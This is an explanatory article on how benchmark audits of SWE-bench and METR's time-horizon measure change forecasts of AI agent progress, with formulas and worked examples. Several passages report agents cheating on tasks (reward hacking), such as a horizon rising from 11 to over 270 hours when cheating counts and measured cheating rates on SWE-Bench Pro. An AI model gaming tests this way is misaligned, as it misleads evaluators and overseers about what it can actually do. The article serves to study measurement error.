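# Revising AI agent capability trends after benchmark audits

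## How agent benchmarks become forecasts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line to read files and run programs, and choosing each command based on the output of the last. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks (the task suite) and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers run successive models on the same benchmark, plot their scores against their release dates, and extend the line to estimate when agents will be able to do work they can't do yet. Any error in the scores therefore affects the forecast. A benchmark audit is a later check of the tasks, tests, recorded runs or statistics. Audits of the best-known agent benchmarks have found many problems, including agents that cheated, tests that passed bad work or rejected good work, tasks that nobody could do, and a mistake in the curve fitting. Revising a capability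 trend means redoing the whole calculation to account for such findings and seeing which forecast dates change and by how much.

Most of the evidence comes from the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks and the time-horizon measure developed by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent evaluator of AI models.

### What a task looks like

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started from about 90,000 GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Each of these became a task. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists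 the lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs a test suite that is hidden from the model. To resolve the task, the patch must pass the tests that reveal the issue and must not break the tests of existing behaviour (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

One of these tasks, sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension formats the section "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, edited the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on. The attempt counted as a failure because it failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off.

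In those first experiments, the models received the code in their prompt and wrote a patch in a single attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Today's agents search the code and run it themselves. Most results now come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after professional developers had vetted them.

METR's tasks vary far more in length, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In one of the longer ones, cuda_backtesting, the agent gets a Python tool for testing trades against past data. It has to make the tool about 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, while preserving everything the tool does. This task has a length of eight hours. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. In between are tasks such as fixing a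 bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes. A program scores every attempt. When the score isn't simply pass or fail, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and uses it to count each run as a success or a failure.

Percentage scores like SWE-bench's are awkward for forecasting because they stop at 100, and 60% on one benchmark bears no fixed relation to 60% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used human working time instead. They wanted a different unit because benchmarks were saturating ever faster and nobody had an intuitive way to compare models of very different ability.

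### The time horizon, step by step

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For most tasks, it paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to work in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which averages their logarithms so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

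Next, METR runs each model several times on every task. The 2025 paper used about eight runs, but METR now launches six, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new measurements. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating before the scores become final.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so doubling that time from 15 to 30 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as doubling it from four hours to eight.

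The last step is to find the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This is the model's 50% time horizon. It was 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to about 15 minutes.

A METR note, written nine months later by one of the paper's main authors, describes this number as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. People misread it as the time for which an agent can run unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* calls it "the longest task that the model can complete" before giving the correct definition. That phrase is not quite right, because a model's success varies among tasks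 of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human in the definition is a competent newcomer without background knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to the METR note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

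Finally, the number is imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author said they "have no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### From horizons to a date

A forecast requires time horizons from many models. Researchers plot these against the models' release dates, using a logarithmic scale for the horizons so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double.

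In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizons of AI models released between 2019 and 2025 had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper counts 13 of them in its introduction but 11 in its closing summary. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. A later version for the NeurIPS conference, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and keeps the seven-month figure. METR has re-estimated horizons on a larger task suite since the March 2025 paper.

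To get a date out of this, a forecaster picks a milestone, a capability level whose date the extended line will supply. Kwa and colleagues took a horizon of one month, which they set at 167 working hours. Their reasoning was that a month is about when a new employee finishes learning the job and starts to be useful, and that a system able to do a month's work even half the time would probably transform society. The calculation is short. If a model released at time $t_0$ has horizon $h_0$, the doubling time is $D$ and the milestone is $M$, then the trend reaches the milestone at

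$$t_M = t_0 + D \cdot \log_2(M / h_0)$$

Growing from o1's 39 minutes to 167 hours requires eight doublings, a factor of about 257. At the paper's rate for this example, one doubling every 218 days, that takes 4.8 years from o1's release. The fuller analysis repeated the calculation thousands of times on perturbed data and gave a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

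That interval understates the real uncertainty, as the paper acknowledges. It covers noise in the tasks, runs and models, but not a change in the growth rate or the possibility that progress on tidy, automatically scored tasks does not carry over to ordinary work. The data already gave some warning of a change in the growth rate. A trend line fitted to the 2024 and 2025 models alone put half the probability of one-month AI in 2027 and early 2028, though it used only six models. As a partial check on whether progress carries over to ordinary work, the researchers rated their longer tasks for "messiness" (such as unclear goals, limited resources and changing surroundings). Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. However, none of the tasks was very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and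 15.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which comes with human estimates of how long each task takes. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was only about 70 days, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would make weak models look weaker than they are and progress look faster. If they are right, errors in human time estimates had already distorted a measured rate of progress in the paper that introduced the measure.

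In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the trend to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The best model's horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by year's end. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a single measurement that uncertain is weak evidence about the trend's slope. The interval was so wide because METR's suite has few very long tasks and the leading models had nearly exhausted it. METR now warns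 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

### What an audit can find

There are two kinds of scoring error. A false pass is an attempt scored as a success although the agent did not properly do the task. A false failure is an attempt scored as a failure although the work was acceptable or nobody could fairly have done the task. Both have several causes, and some benchmark faults do not involve scoring.

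- Cheating produces false passes: the agent raises its score by exploiting the test environment or using forbidden methods, which researchers also call reward hacking. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.
- Weak tests produce false passes too. Had nobody written a Sphinx test with the setting switched off, SWE-Llama's faulty patch might have counted as a solution.
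- Strict tests produce false failures, for instance by demanding a detail that the issue never mentions. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) recounts how human engineers filtered out overly restrictive tests by hand to make SWE-bench Verified.
- Broken tasks defeat every honest attempt. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) attributes the unsolvable tasks in the original SWE-bench to underspecified issues, misleading tests and fragile software environments.
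- Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its issues and fixes are public on GitHub; METR keeps most of its tasks private.
- Errors in human times put a task at the wrong place on the horizontal axis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%.
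- Errors in the statistics can spoil a horizon even when every score is right. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the curve's shape, because tasks hardly get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

To correct a forecast after an audit, the forecaster repeats the original steps in order. The forecaster first changes false passes to failures and false failures to successes, and removes broken tasks from the suite. Each affected model's curve is then refitted, because the change in its time horizon depends on which tasks were scored wrongly. A false pass on an eight-hour task can lengthen the horizon considerably, while one on a one-minute task that the model nearly always solves makes almost no difference. SWE-bench reports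 percentages, so its corrected scores go straight into the trend without a curve. For time horizons, the forecaster fits a new line through the corrected values to get a new doubling time, then uses it with the latest model's corrected horizon to recalculate the milestone date. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with other measures of progress, preferably ones with different tasks and different tests, since auditors find only the faults they thought to look for.

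## Which errors change the rate of progress

Two audits can cut the latest model's time horizon by the same amount but change the forecast by very different amounts, depending on whether the older models' horizons were also too long. If the same fault lengthened all the horizons by the same factor, the measured rate of progress was right and the forecast just started too high. If the older horizons were about right, the error grew over time and accounts for some of the apparent progress.

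The inflation factor, $k$, is a model's measured time horizon divided by its corrected one. Assume for now that the correction is perfect, so that the corrected horizon is the true one. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use, the factor becomes a distance:

$$\log_2(h_{\text{measured}}) = \log_2(h_{\text{true}}) + \log_2(k)$$

Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so an inflation factor of 2 puts a model one doubling too high, and a factor of 1.4 puts it about half a doubling too high. A factor below 1 means the error made the model look weaker than it is.

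### Constant errors

When $k$ is the same for every model, every point on the plot is too high by the same distance. The line through the points keeps its slope, so the doubling time $D$ is correct. The true line simply reaches every milestone later:

$$\text{delay} = D \cdot \log_2(k)$$

Suppose the true time horizon of a series of models doubles every six months and has now reached two hours, but a scoring fault has doubled every measured horizon in the series. The latest model then seems to have a horizon of four hours, so a forecaster expects 64 hours after four more doublings, or 24 months. It will really take five doublings, or 30 months. The delay is six months for every milestone.

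Even large constant errors shift arrival dates fairly little, because the shift depends on the logarithm of the error. Kwa and colleagues estimated that measurements wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings at seven months each, would change arrival dates by only about two years. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error in human task times, equal in size to the spread between people. It moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about eight months at the same rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

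*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another statistical reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's trend, so a constant tenfold error amounts to a delay of 13 months. It also reports that four different curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. The delay formula assumes a straight-line trend. If growth speeds up, models will make up the missing doublings faster, shortening the delay.

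### Errors that grow

Now suppose the fault had no effect on the first model in the invented series, but its effect grew steadily until it doubled the latest model's horizon 24 months later.

| Month | True horizon | Inflation factor | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 1.00 | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 | 15 minutes | 1.19 | 18 minutes |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 1.41 | 42 minutes |
| 18 | 1 hour | 1.68 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
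| 24 | 2 hours | 2.00 | 4 hours |

The true horizon doubled four times in 24 months, but the measured one doubled five times. Growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, so if $k$ grows by $g$ doublings a month,

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{true}}} + g$$

Here $g$ is 1/24, and 1/6 + 1/24 = 5/24. The measured doubling time is therefore 24/5, or 4.8 months, instead of six.

A forecaster who trusts the measurements will expect the horizon to rise from four hours to 64 in about 19 months, which is four doublings of 4.8 months each. The correct answer is 30 months. Correcting only the latest horizon, to two hours, gives 24 months, and so does correcting only the doubling time, to six months.

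For a milestone $M$, the full delay is

$$D_{\text{true}} \cdot \log_2(k) + (D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{measured}}) \cdot \log_2(M / h_{\text{measured}})$$

where $k$ and $h_{\text{measured}}$ belong to the latest model. The first term is the six months from before. The second is the cost of the wrong rate, and it grows with the distance to the milestone. It adds about five months at 64 hours, for a total delay of 11. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the total is 17 months.

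In long forecasts, errors in the growth rate can outweigh errors in the starting level. When Kwa and colleagues extended the trend from o1 to a one-month horizon, halving o1's horizon delayed the projected date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

The rate is easy to correct by counting spurious doublings. In the invented series, one of the five measured doublings was spurious, so the true doubling time is 5/4 of the measured one. A single spurious doubling matters much less in a long record. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and one spurious doubling over that whole range would make the true doubling time only 8% longer than the measured one. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) relies on this range to argue that even errors which vary with task length would hardly affect the long-run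 doubling time. For the same reason, the long-run doubling time hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Errors can affect claims about a single year much more. The note adds that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic mistake in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

The inflation factor, $k$, can also grow because an underestimate shrinks. This seems to have happened in Kwa and colleagues' trend on SWE-bench Verified, where they suspected that annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. Between a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the time horizon rose 43-fold on that benchmark but less than fivefold on METR's own tasks. If the horizons on METR's tasks were correct, $k$ rose from about 0.14 to 1.3. The researchers used a value of 3.9 minutes for tasks that annotators had put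 at under 15 minutes, but contractors averaged about 33 minutes on the four they tried. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour category took about as long as expected.

### Percentage scores

Constant errors do change the slope of a percentage score like SWE-bench's. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really does properly. If the tests wrongly pass a share $f$ of its genuine failures, then

$$\text{measured score} = p + f(1 - p)$$

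With $f$ at 10%, an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks scores 28%, and one that solves 60% scores 64%. The weaker agent gains eight points and the stronger one four, because the stronger one has fewer failures that the tests can wrongly pass. If the true score took two years to rise from 20% to 60%, it rose 20 points a year, but the measured score rose only 18 points a year.

Multiple-choice exams have the same problem with lucky guesses. On some of METR's shortest tasks, a model has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer. Kwa and colleagues ignored this after finding that it affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the weakest models.

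If $f$ grows, the measured slope can be too steep instead of too flat. If $f$ rises from zero to 20% while the true score goes from 20% to 60% over two years, the measured score goes from 20% to 68%, or 24 points a year instead of 20. But $f$ has to grow fast enough to outweigh the flattening. For an agent with a true score of 60% that is gaining 20 points a year, with $f$ already at 10%, the measured slope is too steep only if $f$ is rising by more than five points a year.

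Broken tasks work in the other direction. If nobody can pass a share $u$ of the tasks, and $p$ is now the agent's success rate on the sound ones, then

$$\text{measured score} = (1 - u)p$$

When $u$ is 15%, legitimate work can score no higher than a ceiling of 85%. The table shows each fault alone and then both together, with tests that wrongly pass 10% of all failed attempts, including those on broken tasks.

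| True score | 10% of failures passed | 15% of tasks broken | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 17% | 25.3% |
| 60% | 64% | 51% | 55.9% |
| 80% | 82% | 68% | 71.2% |
| 98% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

Between the last two rows, the agents' real failure rate fell tenfold, from 20% to 2%, but the measured rate in the column for broken tasks only about halved, from 32% to 16.7%. Anyone who assumes a perfect agent would score 100% will wrongly conclude that progress is stalling with a sixth of the tasks unsolved.

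The last column shows the two faults together. Both flatten the slope, so a real gain of 40 points between the first two rows appears as 31. This is easy to miss because the errors can seem to cancel. At a true score of 60%, the measurement is only about four points off. When an agent scores above a benchmark's ceiling, at least some of its passes must be false.

Percentage scores would be a poor measure of the rate of progress even if scoring were perfect. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each added unit represents the same amount of improvement. Time horizons are open to the same objection. Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An audit can recover the true trend in a benchmark's own units, but equal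 steps on that trend may still represent unequal gains in ability.

### The same faults in a time horizon

False passes and broken tasks also affect time horizons, and the size of the effect can be estimated from the logistic curve. The curve's slope, $\beta$, sets how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original task suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

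Suppose the tests pass the same share $f$ of genuine failures at every task length. The measured success rate is then 50% at the length where the true odds of success are $1 - 2f$ to 1. This point lies beyond the true horizon by

$$\log_2(k) = \frac{-\ln(1 - 2f)}{\beta}$$

doublings. With $f$ at 10%, $k$ is 1.3. At 20% it is 1.8, at 30% it is 2.9 and at 40% it is 6.4. At 50% the measured success rate never falls below half, however long the task, and no finite horizon exists. That is how a model's horizon can run to hundreds of hours when METR counts its cheating as success. The twofold inflation in the invented series corresponds to tests that pass about 23% of genuine failures.

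If $f$ and $\beta$ are the same for every model, so is $k$. A constant share of false passes therefore does not change the doubling time, although it makes a percentage score rise more slowly. If $f$ rises by the same number of points each year, $k$ grows faster and faster, and the time horizon appears to accelerate even though the true trend is steady.

Broken tasks that are scattered evenly have the opposite effect. A share $u$ of 15% multiplies every 50% horizon by 0.66 and again leaves the doubling time unchanged. Horizons at high reliability levels fall far more. With 15% of tasks broken, no agent can have a 90% horizon. METR gives the example of a benchmark where faulty tasks cap scores at 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

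These formulas are approximations because they calculate the horizon directly from the success rates, whereas METR fits a smooth curve to all the tasks at once. They also assume that faults are spread evenly, which is often untrue. If the broken tasks are mostly long ones, they will barely affect the results of old models, which would have failed them anyway. But they will lower the measured horizons of the newest models, whose inflation factor will fall below 1, and the doubling time will look too long. If the tests for long tasks are easier to pass with a wrong solution, the doubling time will look too short.

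### Record scores and recent slopes

Trend lines usually follow the best model at each date. In its comparison of domains, METR kept only models whose horizon was longer than any earlier model's. This rule favours models with lucky or inflated scores. If five models all have a true horizon of four hours, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest-scoring one will seem, on average, to have a horizon of about six hours.

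The error from selection stays constant if the number of competing models does, and grows if that number grows. If the invented series had two contenders at each date at the start and ten by the end, the inflation from selection alone would rise from a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 over the 24 months, and the measured doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of six.

The selection of record-holders is affected only by errors that differ between models. Kwa and colleagues found that most of the error in their horizons was shared, since every model faced the same tasks and an unusually easy set would help them all. This is why they trusted the slope more than any single horizon. Errors from cheating are not shared in this way, because some models cheat much more than others, and choosing record-holders favors the ones that gained most. An auditor who lowers a record score should therefore choose the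 record-holders again. For example, if a model measured at eight hours really had a horizon of four, a later model accurately measured at six hours should be added to the trend line, because the false record had excluded it.

The newest model also has an outsized influence on a short trend, because the points at the ends of a least-squares line tilt it most. If every measurement in the invented series is correct except the last, which is double its true value, the fitted doubling time falls from six months to five. Starting from the inflated four hours, the forecaster will then expect models to reach 64 hours in 20 months instead of 30 months. That forecast is nearly as wrong as the one made when the error had been growing for two years. The same error in the middle model wouldn't tilt the line, and in the first model it would lengthen the doubling time to 7.5 months. With 13 models spaced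 evenly over six years, doubling the last measurement shortens the doubling time only to 5.8 months.

The newest horizons are the hardest to measure because those models have nearly exhausted the task suite. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had steepened the trend by lengthening the horizons of strong models and shortening those of weak ones. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) suspects a similar bias in the human times. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which mainly inflates the horizons of the most capable models. Kwa and colleagues had worried about the opposite, that counting only successful human attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are and hides some of the progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have received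 the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

An audit of only the newest model can't establish the rate of progress. Suppose auditors of the invented series have a measured doubling time of 4.8 months and find that the latest horizon is two hours instead of four. If every earlier horizon was also twice too long, the doubling time stays at 4.8 months and a 64-hour horizon is 24 months away. If the first horizon was correct and the error grew steadily, the doubling time rises to six months and a 64-hour horizon is 30 months away. To determine which date is right, the auditors have to recheck the old runs by the same rules as the new ones and compare the errors in old and new models.

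## Correcting SWE-bench scores and their trend

In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It stopped reporting Verified scores after the first audit and withdrew its recommendation of Pro after the second. Both audits counted faulty tasks, but to correct the trend, a forecaster needs corrected scores for a series of older and newer models, which OpenAI did not publish. The counts still limit how fast agents can have improved. Other researchers have rescored individual patches, which gives more direct evidence of how large the errors are and a little evidence of whether they grew.

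### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

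The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the issue never mentions. In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not contain that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked functions that the issue does not describe. For example, sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, and the task's tests cover all three even though its description covers only one. The other seven had assorted problems.

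The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that OpenAI selected. If it held for the whole benchmark, 297 of the 500 tasks would be flawed, yet the best agents pass about 400.

The selection also determined which kind of error the reviewers could find. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, its engineers mostly saw false failures, in which overly demanding tests reject correct solutions. False passes occur only among successful attempts. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, which could mean that it solved them or that weak tests accepted wrong solutions. The audit therefore gives no estimate of false passes, and correcting scores for the faults it found can only raise them.

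OpenAI did find contamination, which has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and dated it to around Django 4.1, the version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID.

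Rescoring patches does not remove the effect of contamination, because a patch that a model remembers can be correct. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to scores. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination in the public results of 134 agents on Verified. The top ten agents did no better on older tasks than on newer ones. This is weak evidence against contamination, since even the newest tasks were public before those agents came out.

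### The ceiling on Verified

If no agent can legitimately pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score on Verified is 83.6% (418 of 500 tasks). The slowdown then looks like an effect of the benchmark. An agent that scores 74.9% would have solved 89.6% of the sound tasks, and one that scores 80.9% would have solved 96.8%. The failure rate on sound tasks would have fallen by more than two thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%, while the measured failure rate fell by only about a quarter.

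This calculation assumes that agents fail all the flawed tasks, but they pass some. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole gain from 74.9% to 80.9%. If earlier record-holders passed few such tasks, most of the six-month gain could have come from them.

The public leaderboard also contains passes on flawed tasks. When Liu and colleagues retrieved it on July 30, 2026, the two leading agents had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%, which is below the ceiling. But the top ten had solved 449 different tasks between them. Since only 418 are sound, at least 31 of those must be flawed. (That this matches GPT-5.2's number is a coincidence.)

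A single agent that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 flawed tasks. It might have remembered the fixes, cheated, guessed the hidden requirements, or legitimately worked them out from conventions in the surrounding code. The auditors might also have been wrong to think the tasks impossible. A score above the ceiling shows that at least one of these things happened, but not which one.

The real ceiling is probably higher than 84%. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge whether each task's tests require more than its issue states. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks. On average, the top 30 agents still passed 31% of these tasks, compared with 88% of the others. An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions, but some agents happen to choose the one it accepts.

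Scores can also rise over time because the test set-up improves along with the models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch had improved its test environments, its token limits and its scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent. Its default graph now leaves out the earlier results. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved between 168 and 317 Verified tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 30 percentage points. A forecaster who corrects the scoring but combines results from different set-ups can still misestimate the rate of improvement.

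### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 software projects. Fixes often involve several files, and each task includes written requirements as well as a problem statement. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a period that partly overlaps with the apparent slowdown on Verified.

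In July 2026, five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all the public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

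The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so allow false passes. The agent-assisted review found these tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), while the engineers found them to be the main problem in 9.4% (about 69). The other main categories were overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts, which all tend to cause false failures.

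Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired the whole benchmark, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. In about half of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the test environment. The estimate of 200 broken tasks may therefore be too low, although not every repair means that a score was wrong.

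### How much did Pro scores really rise?

OpenAI's audit reports how many tasks are broken but not how many of those each model passed. The corrected gain depends on both numbers, so a forecaster can only calculate the highest and lowest scores that a model could have had on the sound tasks.

With 200 broken tasks, 531 are sound. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, so its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 73% (if it passed all 200 broken tasks and 387 sound ones) to 100% (if it passed all 531 sound tasks and 56 broken ones). The earlier score of 23.3% corresponds to 170 passes, so the score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 0% (if all the passes were on broken tasks) to 32% (if all were on sound ones).

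| | Measured | Lowest possible on sound tasks | Highest possible on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | 23.3% | 0% | 32% |
| Later score | 80.3% | 73% | 100% |
| Gain | 57 points | 41 points | 100 points |

The smallest possible gain is the difference between the lowest later score and the highest earlier one. In general, if a model's measured score is $s$ and a share $b$ of the tasks is broken, its score $p$ on the sound tasks must satisfy

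$$\max\left(0, \frac{s-b}{1-b}\right) \le p \le \min\left(1, \frac{s}{1-b}\right)$$

With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the gain is between 35 and 100 points. These bounds assume the scores on the remaining tasks are correct, so further false passes or failures would widen them.

The same calculation for Verified, with 82 flawed tasks, can't establish whether performance on the sound tasks rose or fell. An agent that scored 74.9% could have solved between 70% and 90% of the sound tasks, and one that scored 80.9% could have solved between 77% and 97%. The change over those six months was therefore between a loss of 12 percentage points and a gain of 27.

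With per-task results for each model and a list of the broken tasks, a forecaster could replace these ranges with single scores by dropping the broken tasks and counting each model's passes on the rest. The SWE-bench maintainers publish per-task results for agents on the Verified leaderboard, but lists of broken tasks are harder to get. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a version of Pro that excludes 113 tasks with published evidence of a fault. Only one of those exclusions relied on OpenAI's audit.

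In the meantime, results on Verified allow a rough estimate. The top 30 agents there passed tasks flagged by Aggarwal and Hu about a third as often as the other tasks. If both record-holders on Pro passed broken tasks at 35% of their rate on sound ones, they solved about 28% and 98% of the sound tasks. In that case, the real gain was 69 points, and the broken tasks reduced the measured gain to 57.

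Results on the repaired benchmark also suggest that the later score was near the top of its range. Dan and colleagues tested 11 recent systems on the 642 remaining tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest system, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with the old ones, because the team had added missing requirements to many of the instructions and some of the systems may be better than the one that scored 80.3%. But if that model solved at least 89% of the sound tasks, the gain was at least the measured 57 points, regardless of how many of them the earlier model solved.

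Cheating makes this less certain, because it can also produce false passes on sound tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared models on matched sets of Pro tasks that the models had passed. They confirmed cheating on 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

### Correcting for known error rates

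When auditors have checked a sample of both passes and failures, they can do better than bounds. They can extend the earlier formula for false passes, in which $p$ is the true score and $f$ the share of genuine failures that pass, by adding $r$, the share of good attempts that the tests reject:

$$m = (1-r)p + f(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the corrected score:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{1-f-r}$$

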